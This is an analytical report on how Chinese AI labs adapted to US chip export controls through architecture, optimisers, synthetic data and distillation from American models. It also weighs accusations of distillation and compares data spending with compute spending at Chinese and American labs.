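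A developer under a FLOP cap would probably not copy phi-4's design. phi-4 was trained on 700 tokens per parameter, which makes sense for a model that must run on little compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that usually makes the best use of training compute, the same 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP would produce a model with about 83 billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. That model would need more compute to run but could store more facts. phi-4's results may therefore understate what good data can do with this much training compute, if Microsoft's methods work as well for larger models. The small improvement from phi-3-small to phi-3-medium is a reason to doubt that the methods would work as well without further changes.

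Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, a developer could train a model like phi-4 if it got approval. With teacher models stronger than GPT-4o, it could probably do better than Microsoft did in 2024. Once its own models were as capable as those teacher models, it would have to rely more on problems whose answers it could check.

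## What did Chinese labs change when chips became scarce?

Chinese labs responded to the chip shortage by changing their model designs, training software and data, while continuing to increase the size of their training runs. Most of the compute savings they have measured come from model design and training methods. They also did a great deal of work on data, but rarely reported how much compute it saved.

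### The supply of chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the chips developers use to train the largest models, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024 (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

Chinese companies could still buy some AI chips after each round of US export controls. Nvidia designed the H800 for China to comply with the 2022 rules. It does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The 2023 rules banned the H800, so Nvidia offered the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic. In 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, and Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge on its H20 stock. The government resumed licensing later that year.

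Labs could also keep using the chips they already had. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s. The Beijing company Moonshot AI also used them to train Kimi K2, according to the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). Moonshot released that model nearly two years after the H800 ban. Chinese labs can get more compute by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The rented chips may be outside China.

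The H800 was not much of a handicap for a single training run. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.788 million H800-hours. V3 activates 37 billion parameters per token, so the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.2 × 10¹⁸ per H800-hour. Li and colleagues got about as much per hour from H100s. DeepSeek kept up partly by using 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster than the usual 16-bit kind.

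The shortage is clearer in the total compute that labs can afford. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. MiniMax and Zhipu are two of China's smaller developers, but Alibaba, which owns a large cloud business, is probably better supplied.

The gap in individual training runs has grown less. Epoch AI puts R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and speculatively estimates that OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, took ten times that. Chinese runs have also kept growing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about three times as much training compute as V3. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, activates 104 billion parameters per token, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). K2 activates 32 billion, so each training token took over three times as much compute for K3.

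Export controls have been much looser than the caps Scher and colleagues propose. Even V3 and K2 each used about three times the compute those caps would allow.

Scarce chips caused more trouble for experiments and customer service capacity than for final training runs. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu used much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it was short of compute, according to the newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Such a shortage gives a lab a strong reason to reduce the compute its models need to run. A cap on training runs alone would not create the same pressure.

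### The reported savings

The table sorts the main changes by kind. Only some of them have a measured gain.

| Kind | Change | Model | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Latent attention | DeepSeek-V3 | Less memory for long texts |
| Architecture | More experts, same number active | Kimi K2 | 1.15× compute multiplier over DeepSeek-V3's ratio |
| Architecture | Half as many attention heads | Kimi K2 | About 45% less compute to run at 128,000 tokens |
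| Architecture | Sparse attention | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Similar scores, with less compute for long texts |
| Architecture | Compressed attention | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73% less compute per token and 90% less memory than V3.2 at 1 million tokens |
| Systems engineering | 8-bit training | DeepSeek-V3 | Faster arithmetic |
| Systems engineering | Less precise index scores | DeepSeek-V4 | 2× faster selection of earlier text |
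| Optimiser | Muon | Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4 | About 2× in Moonshot's tests |
| RL method | Scoring answers against each other | DeepSeek-R1 | No second model to predict rewards |
| RL method | Merging specialists by distillation | DeepSeek-V4 | Little loss of specialist skills |
| Data | Rephrased knowledge text | Kimi K2 | SimpleQA score of 28.9% instead of 23.8% |
| Data | Synthetic agent tasks | Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Better use of unfamiliar tools |
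| Several kinds | New architecture, training and data | Kimi K3 | About 2.5× over Kimi K2 |

DeepSeek's best-known savings are in architecture and engineering. Its V3 model has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's small networks, or experts, for each token. Moonshot's K2 extended this design by raising the total number of experts from 256 to 384 while keeping eight active per token. In Moonshot's small-scale tests, models with V3's ratio of total to active experts needed 1.15 times as much compute as models with K2's ratio to reach the same loss, and models with a ratio of eight needed 1.69 times as much.

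Other changes concern attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. A standard model compares each new token with every earlier one and stores a set of numbers for each, so long texts take a lot of computation and memory. Latent attention compresses those numbers. In DeepSeek-V3.2, a small scoring module also selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, and the model uses only those.

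V3.2 isolates the effect of architecture better than most models do because DeepSeek changed little else at first. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company added sparse attention to an existing model and continued training it on the same mix of data as before. The new model scored about as well as the old one and took much less compute to run on long texts, so better data can't explain the saving. The conversion used about 944 billion tokens and roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP, around 6% of V3's training compute.

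The largest measured saving in training compute came from Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of text). Moonshot first tested Muon at scale in its Moonlight model, which performed better with fewer operations, according to Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight*. Moonshot estimated that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW, the usual optimiser. Muon tended to make training unstable in larger models, so Moonshot added a step that shrinks certain parameters when the numbers in the attention calculation grow too large. It then trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss. DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4.

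DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, GRPO, has a model answer the same question several times, then scores each answer by comparing its reward with the group's average. Developers therefore don't have to train a second model to predict what reward to expect.

Whether these savings would help under a cap depends on what the cap limits. 8-bit arithmetic, like other ways of speeding up calculation, helps only under a hardware cap, while Muon and sparser experts also help under a FLOP cap. More efficient attention mostly benefits users with long documents, though it also saves training compute in reinforcement learning, where models write very long answers.

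The labs also made different choices with the same hardware. Moonshot had H800s too, but it used 8-bit numbers only to store some intermediate results, because early tests suggested that calculating with them might make the model worse.

Z.ai borrowed from both companies. GLM-4.5 uses Muon, and GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention. Z.ai also increased its training text from 23 trillion tokens for GLM-4.5 to 28.5 trillion for GLM-5.

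Moonshot's Kimi team (2026) reports a gain of about 2.5× in "overall scaling efficiency" for Kimi K3 over K2. The team attributes this to architecture and to "refined training and data recipes" but does not say how much each contributed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model, describes a test of one of K3's architectural changes, a less compute-intensive form of attention called Kimi Delta Attention. It lowered loss by about 0.02 compared with a similar method and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. Nobody has published a similar test of K3's data.

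K3 came out a year after K2, and its 2.5× efficiency gain is slightly below the lowest central estimate of yearly progress across the industry in Ho's review, and well below Ho's own best guess of 10×. The measures differ, since Ho's figure includes post-training, but K3's gain is not evidence that a lab short of chips improved its efficiency unusually fast.

### Rewritten text

Moonshot describes synthetic text as a key advance in K2's pretraining data over its previous model's. It says it used synthetic text because good human writing is scarce, and doesn't mention chips. A model learns too few facts from one pass through a text full of them, but it may memorise the wording if the text is repeated.

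Moonshot therefore had a language model rewrite the text in different styles and from different perspectives. Models tend to shorten long documents or leave things out when rewriting them, so the team split each document into segments and had the model rewrite them in order, with the earlier text as context. The team then joined the segments and checked that each rewritten passage kept the meaning of the original.

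To test the method, the team trained an early version of K2 in three ways and measured its recall of facts on SimpleQA. The model scored 23.76% after ten passes over the original text, 27.39% after ten passes over one rewritten version, and 28.94% after a single pass over ten different rewritten versions. A single rewriting thus produced about 70% of the improvement. For K2 itself, Moonshot rephrased each collection of text at most twice.

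The three tests involve roughly the same amount of training, so the improvement probably comes from the rewriting. But Moonshot does not report how much compute the rewriting took, or how much extra training on ordinary text would have produced the same score. Without those figures, nobody can calculate a compute multiplier. The result suggests that training on synthetic text need not leave a model with weak factual knowledge, as it did the Phi models, as long as the text stays close to a factual source.

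For mathematics, Moonshot rewrote good documents in the style of a student's learning notes and translated material from other languages into English. It described the results as promising but said it was still investigating whether synthetic data could support continued scaling. It listed difficulties such as keeping facts accurate across many kinds of sources and avoiding invented claims.

### Synthetic tasks for agents

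The labs generated another kind of data to train agents, which are models that use tools to complete multi-step tasks. Ordinary text contains few records of such work.

Moonshot began with more than 3,000 real tools from the code-sharing site GitHub and had models invent over 20,000 more, in fields such as financial trading and robot control. It combined these tools with different instructions to create thousands of agents, and gave each agent tasks with written criteria for success. Other models simulated the users and the tools, including occasional tool failures. A judge model discarded every attempt that did not meet the criteria. For programming tasks, Moonshot ran the code, because a simulation might not show correctly whether it worked. The process produced tens of thousands of examples for K2 to imitate.

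DeepSeek's method for V3.2 depended more on automatic checks. An agent collected information on a subject such as travel, stored it in a database and wrote tools for searching it. It then wrote a simple task, a solution that could reach the database only through those tools, and a program to check the solution. If the solution failed, the agent revised it or the checking program. Once the solution passed, the agent made the task harder and repeated the process.

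One resulting task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, with second-day spending limits that depend on the price of the hotel. Finding such a plan takes a long search, but a program can check one easily. DeepSeek kept only tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

The model that created these tasks solved only 12% of a sample of 50, and the best American models solved at most 62%. A model can therefore generate problems above its own level without a stronger teacher, which matters for a developer whose computing power is capped.

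Selecting the tasks probably took little compute. If each attempt used 50,000 tokens, 100 attempts at each of the 4,417 tasks would have taken about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/2,000 of V3's training compute. Attempts at discarded tasks would add to this.

These fully synthetic environments supplied only about 5% of V3.2's roughly 85,000 agent tasks. The largest group was about 50,000 search questions that models wrote about obscure subjects. DeepSeek kept a question only if it could confirm the reference answer and several other models had all answered incorrectly. Nearly 25,000 more tasks came from real software bugs on GitHub. DeepSeek kept a bug only if the original programmer's fix made at least one failing test pass and didn't break any passing tests.

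Alibaba also used a fully automatic process, without human annotation, to produce the training data for an online research agent described in *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025). The model activates only 3.3 billion parameters per token, and Alibaba reports record scores on several tests of research skills.

This work needs a lot of computing equipment besides AI chips. Each attempt at a task runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can use tools without affecting anything else. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a system that runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, and Moonshot created 51.2 million of them while training and testing K3. Sandboxes mainly use ordinary processors and memory, which are easier for Chinese companies to buy, but the agents themselves still need AI chips.

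### Was data the main lever?

DeepSeek credits data with some, but not most, of its progress on the weaknesses of open models. In late 2025, its V3.2 team named three such weaknesses: inefficient attention, too little compute for post-training, and poor performance as agents. The team addressed them with a new architecture, more compute and synthetic tasks, respectively. Compute for reinforcement learning rose above 10% of the compute used for pretraining, and the team attributes V3.2's gains in reasoning to this increase. In this case data complemented compute instead of replacing it, because the synthetic tasks gave DeepSeek a productive way to use more compute.

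Comparing V3.2 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, roughly shows the combined effect of DeepSeek's improvements. Before post-training, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most benchmarks but did worse on one of the two coding tests and on competition mathematics. It activates 13 billion parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter less than V3 alone took. DeepSeek credits a combination of better architecture, data and training methods. Without a version of V4-Flash trained on the older data, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

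The case for data is stronger at Alibaba, whose Qwen3 was Millidge's main example. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as it used for the previous version. It used earlier Qwen models to extract text from PDF documents and to write textbooks, questions and code. But training on the extra text took more compute, so Qwen3 does not show what better data could do under a compute cap.

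Outside commentators hardly mentioned data when discussing DeepSeek's R1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that they attributed the model's low cost to architecture, reinforcement learning and clever engineering under export controls. But they could judge only what DeepSeek had published, and Chinese labs publish far more about architecture than about data.

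DeepSeek's V4 report is more than 50 pages long, but only two paragraphs cover the content and preparation of the pretraining data. According to those paragraphs, DeepSeek filtered out mass-produced web pages, collected more text in other languages and favoured long documents such as scientific papers, but they include no measurements. Moonshot described K3's new architecture at launch but did not disclose the training data, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

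One practical reason for this imbalance is that a company releasing a model's parameters must also disclose its architecture, or nobody could run it, but can keep the data secret. Secrecy protects an advantage over competitors and avoids questions about copyright. A count of published innovations will therefore understate the role of data, perhaps by a lot. Patel and Han's pretraining results with public datasets are another reason to suspect that some of the unexplained gains came from data.

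Nevertheless, DeepSeek probably achieved the low training and running costs that made it famous mainly through architecture and engineering. The sparse-attention test isolates one such saving, and sparse experts and latent attention reduce compute and memory whatever text the model learns from. The reports don't establish what made the models more capable, and data may well have contributed most.

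### Did scarcity make the labs more efficient?

Epoch AI considers an argument that the chip shortage might have led Chinese labs to develop new methods. The argument is that a lab with few chips has to be efficient, and it can try a risky new design because a failed run wastes less computing power. A lab planning a much larger run may prefer a proven method. DeepSeek's latent attention and GRPO fit this account.

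Jin and colleagues provide some evidence that Chinese research changed direction after the 2022 controls. Researchers gave relatively more attention to compressing models, running them efficiently, running them on small devices and adapting them by changing only a few parameters. These methods reduce the compute needed to use or adapt a model, but they don't improve pretraining data. The timing is consistent with a response to the controls, but the worldwide rush to put language models into products in the same years could also explain the shift.

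Scarcity may also have encouraged labs to share. Around major US policy announcements, Chinese developers made more copies of open language-model projects to work on. Jin and colleagues found an average increase of 0.143 copies per project each week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. Labs that build on each other's published methods can avoid repeating expensive experiments. Moonshot's K3 uses DeepSeek's latent attention in a quarter of its attention layers, and DeepSeek's V4 uses the optimiser that Moonshot had shown would work in large models.

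But many of the methods came from places with plenty of chips. Epoch AI points out that researchers at OpenAI and Google developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer. Keller Jordan and colleagues in the United States introduced Muon before Moonshot adapted it. DeepSeek took multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens ahead, from work at Meta. It also took one of its methods for stabilising V4's training from OpenAI. Among the data methods, Moonshot's rephrasing drew on WRAP, a method from researchers at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, and its mathematics notes followed SwallowMath, a Japanese project.

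Epoch AI expects labs with more compute to discover new methods faster, because they can run more experiments and test ideas at scale. They can also copy whatever Chinese labs publish. If both sides adopt the same efficiency improvement, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. Epoch AI thinks that training on the outputs of stronger models helps labs with less compute more than their own inventions do, although probably not enough to close the gap.

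Chinese developers have not claimed that efficiency made up for the chip shortage. In late 2025 DeepSeek wrote that the gap between open and closed models appeared to be widening, and in 2026 it estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was three to six months behind the best American models. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between China and the United States may be growing.

Moonshot responded by building a bigger model, K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company argued that open models had improved quickly in reinforcement learning but had mostly stopped growing at around 1 trillion parameters, and that pretraining had to catch up. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, so K3, unlike R1, was not a discount alternative to American models. Nearly four years after the first chip controls, Moonshot was still trying to close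 the gap partly by using more compute, which a global cap would prevent.

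## How much did Chinese labs gain from training on American models' outputs?

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026, from patchy evidence, that training on the outputs of American models had probably let some Chinese labs reach a given level of ability with several times less compute, but not ten times less. American companies and officials have since made much more detailed accusations, but these are mostly about how often Chinese labs queried American models, which is a poor measure of how much the labs' own models improved.

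### Why a lab short of chips would buy answers

To generate good answers to hard problems, a lab needs a model that can solve them and a lot of compute to run it. If the lab instead buys answers from a company with a stronger model, the seller provides that compute. The lab can then keep the useful answers and train any number of its own models on them.

A former Alibaba engineer described this attraction in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters article from November. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.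 If each example had 5,000 tokens, one pass would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly 20 H100-hours.

In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described a more systematic process. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the responses, and trained smaller Qwen models on the result. Microsoft had used OpenAI's models similarly for Phi. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic has a similar rule.

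The Reuters review is good evidence that distillation is common in China. It is weaker evidence of what the leading labs gained, because many of the documents concern small models for particular jobs, and the Chinese government encourages distillation mainly to make AI cheap enough for factories. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

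### How much compute it saves

The clearest published example of training on another model's outputs uses a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the trained models' scores with R1's on AIME (a mathematics competition) and the MATH and GPQA benchmarks.

| Model | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) |
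|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 4 × 10²⁴ | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 7.6 × 10²³ | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The compute figures for the students are rough estimates that assume Alibaba pretrained each one on 18 trillion tokens, half as many as it used for Qwen3. One pass through R1's examples would add about 0.02% to that compute.

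The 7-billion-parameter student used about a fifth as much training compute as R1 and scored within five points of it on MATH, but it was more than 20 points behind on the other two tests. The largest student used nearly as much compute as R1 and still scored lower on all three. But Epoch AI finds that the students needed much less pretraining compute than similar models that had no such teacher, several times less for their GPQA scores and orders of magnitude less for their MATH scores.

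The two figures are so far apart that Epoch AI doesn't trust either as a general measure. It looks for broader evidence in Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so the sixfold reduction in tokens is an upper limit on what it contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models are distilled from larger models and may have several times fewer parameters than those models. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models often do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

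These examples measure savings in tokens and parameters, which don't convert directly into compute. Epoch AI concludes that distillation could reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and by much more if the lab cares about only a few. If the reduction were fourfold, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute could do about as well as a lab that had 40% and didn't use distillation.

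The R1 example may also overstate the gains from distillation, because the student models were learning to reason at length for the first time. Epoch AI considers reasoning a much larger efficiency gain than most innovations. A student that can already reason would probably gain less from the next teacher. It would still need its own reinforcement learning, since imitation alone rarely produces good reasoning across many kinds of tasks.

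### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic accused more companies and gave much larger numbers in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
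|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The periods differ, so the table is a poor guide to which company relied on Claude most. But the amounts are large compared with what DeepSeek needed to distill R1. Epoch AI uses AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate of 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would contain about 130 billion tokens, more than 30 times as many as R1's examples. Lambert thought 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

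According to Anthropic, Z.ai used most of its exchanges with Claude to clean up transcripts it had already collected. It also had Claude grade its models' answers, filter training data and write new tasks. If so, not every exchange became a training example, and Z.ai was using an American model for data curation as well as for answers. Its own researchers and chips would otherwise have done this work.

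Anthropic argued in February that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models and therefore did not show that export controls had failed. Anthropic competes with these labs and has long supported export controls, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It can tell from its logs who sent the queries, but not how good the labs' models would have been without them. In September it added that its own research had found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected, but it did not say how large those gains were.

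In a joint advisory in September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They accused DeepSeek of using American models' outputs to train both V3 and R1. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. AsiaOne reported that two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

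The gap may not have narrowed, since some Chinese developers think it may be widening and Epoch AI thinks it has stayed about the same. The savings that Chinese labs have measured from changes to architecture and training methods don't depend on American outputs. Distillation may still be the largest source of some abilities, such as tool use, which Anthropic says the labs targeted. Measuring how much the labs gained would require comparing the same model trained with and without the American data, and no lab has published such a comparison.

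Most of the public replies have come from the Chinese government and Chinese experts. In June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported Anthropic's first accusation against Alibaba, which had not responded to a request for comment. The article quoted Tian Feng, who called distillation a common technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. Tian is a former head of research at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic also accused in September.

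*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the US advisory groundless. The ministry described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use and accused Washington of a double standard. In July, it had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In this response, the ministry objected to calling distillation an attack but didn't address how much Chinese labs gained from it.

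### Late 2026 as a rough test

If Chinese progress depended heavily on American models' outputs, it should slow when those outputs become harder to get. They became harder to get in late 2026, but so did chips, so it would be difficult to tell which shortage caused any slowdown.

Since 19 November, the US has required a licence to supply American chips to foreign data centres that provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), an article on the German news site KIberblick, cites a report that these rented chips were crucial to Moonshot's development of Kimi K3. The new limit is far looser than the caps Scher and colleagues propose, since 750 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about five months.

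OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models harder to distill. Claude, for example, now summarises its reasoning, which makes its transcripts less useful for training other models.

A week after the chip rule took effect, Reuters reported that Z.ai had not yet released GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned for November (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad, which would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027.

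Z.ai's training was already behind schedule when the rule took effect, so the rule probably explains little of the delay up to that point. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of the model Z.ai used as the base for its previous release, and ordinary problems with a much larger training run could have delayed it too.

The effects of chips and distillation are also hard to separate because each changes the value of the other. Without access to a teacher model, a lab needs more compute to generate answers and run reinforcement learning itself, while losing chips reduces its capacity to train on the answers it already has. Separating the two effects would require a lab that lost one kind of access and kept the other. Z.ai comes closest, because it has partly opened a data centre with Chinese chips, while Moonshot relies on rented chips abroad. But Reuters' source expected the chip rule to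 affect Z.ai too, and Moonshot's longer delay is only a forecast. All of this evidence comes from unnamed insiders at two companies.

Moonshot's forecast suggests that it doesn't expect better data to make up quickly for a large loss of compute. To replace what it had lost, the company tried to rent more capacity in Europe, planned to approach Chinese chipmakers, and began distilling models from Google and Meta, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model, and credited its performance to a new design.

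*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) predicted in July that Chinese buyers would adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban because the trade in access to American models was so profitable. The switch to Google and Meta fits that prediction. But Constantin also cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said the safeguards had slowed its work, so restrictions may still slow buyers down even when they can get around them.

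### Distillation without a moving frontier

Distillation depends on someone else training a stronger model. American companies continue to do this under export controls, and each new model gives Chinese labs more to learn from. Anthropic says that when it released a new model while MiniMax was collecting data, MiniMax moved nearly half of its queries to that model within 24 hours.

A global cap would end that supply, although existing teachers could remain useful for some time, particularly to labs that were behind when it began. Training R1 took about four times as much compute as Scher and colleagues would allow. But a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs kept most of R1's ability on the MATH benchmark and would fit under the limit. A capped lab with access to much stronger teachers could presumably do better.

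Chinese labs would gain less from distillation as they caught up, and the leading labs would have little to learn from anyone else's models. Labs could still use distillation to copy any developers that kept improving within the cap, but those improvements would have to come from other sources, such as better algorithms or training on problems with checkable answers.

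## Have money and talent moved into data where compute is scarce?

Chinese labs put more money and people into data in 2026 than before, but American labs, which have far more chips, did so earlier and on a larger scale. Spending figures therefore give little support to the idea that scarce compute pushes developers toward data. The evidence about staff time is more suggestive, because researchers at Chinese labs build much of their training data themselves, and some reportedly label data while they wait for chips.

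### How a shift would show up

If scarce compute pushes labs toward data, then data's share of budgets, staff or research papers should have risen more at labs short of chips than at labs with plenty. For example, if data grew from 5% to 15% of costs at Chinese labs and from 5% to 10% at American ones, only the extra 5 percentage points at the Chinese labs would be evidence that scarcity matters.

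Budget shares can mislead, because data's share rises when spending on compute falls. A lab that spends $900 million on compute and $100 million on data devotes 10% to data. If a shortage cuts its compute spending to $300 million and its data budget stays the same, the share rises to 25%, although the lab has not moved any money into data. To show a shift into data, the amount spent on it has to rise as well.

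Measuring the share of staff who work on data avoids this problem, but the result depends on what counts as data work. An engineer who builds a simulated office for an agent might belong to a data team at one company and a reinforcement learning team at another. Papers are the weakest measure because Chinese labs publish much more about architecture than about data.

### What American labs spend

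Surge AI, Scale AI and Mercor recruit people, including doctors, lawyers and programmers, to write tasks, solutions and grading criteria for AI developers. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts Scale AI's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion. Several labs mostly stopped using Scale after Meta invested in it in 2025, because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were asking for. By then Surge was the larger supplier, with revenue of about $1 billion a year.

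Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% of that came from companies that develop foundation models. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier.

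Prices for RL environments vary widely. A copy of a shopping or food-delivery website costs about $20,000, and Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI has bought hundreds, which comes to several million dollars. Nathan Lambert had heard of American labs paying more than $10 million for a single environment and hundreds of millions of dollars a year in total. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies and that OpenAI spends more on data overall. OpenAI is also building its own human-data team to avoid paying suppliers' margins.

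These are large sums, but the same labs spend far more on compute.

| Item | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI's revenue | Over $1.4 billion | 2024 |
| Surge AI's revenue | About $1 billion | Yearly rate, January 2026 |
| Mercor's revenue | $2 billion | Yearly rate, June 2026 |
| OpenAI's total costs | $34 billion | 2025 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Close to half of those costs | 2025 |
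| Anthropic's compute commitments | Roughly $800 billion | Several years |

Epoch AI puts data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars. If OpenAI spent $1 billion on data in 2025, that was about 3% of its costs and 6% of what it paid Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. If it spent $3 billion, the shares were about 9% and 18%. Data's share of development costs would be higher, because much of the compute serves customers. The figures for OpenAI's total costs and its payments to Microsoft come from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which cites press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts.

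The figure for Anthropic comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the company's filing to go public. Even spread over ten years, Anthropic's commitments would come to $80 billion a year, forty times what Mercor was earning from all its customers in June.

Compute spending may also be growing faster than data spending. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year, or doubling every six months. Mercor expects its annualized revenue to grow by only 40% in the second half of 2026, to $2.8 billion. Mercor is only one data supplier, but the labs with the most compute may well be spending a falling share of their money on data, even as the amounts rise. A lab that couldn't expand its compute as quickly would then spend a larger share on data, even if its data budget grew no faster than Anthropic's.

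Part of the money spent on data pays for compute. Mercor says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. Those salaries presumably exclude what it pays its outside experts, who receive about two thirds of its revenue.

### The Chinese data market

Lambert visited most of China's leading labs in the spring of 2026 and asked whether they bought RL environments from American or Chinese companies. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, published in May, Lambert reported that the labs found the quality of China's data industry relatively poor and often preferred to make data and environments themselves. Researchers spent a meaningful part of their time building environments, and larger companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba could support them with in-house labelling teams.

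The labs most wanted Nvidia chips. Lambert wrote that the shortage was limiting everyone's progress and that the labs would obviously buy more if they could. This suggests that the labs did not see better data as a full replacement for the chips they lacked.

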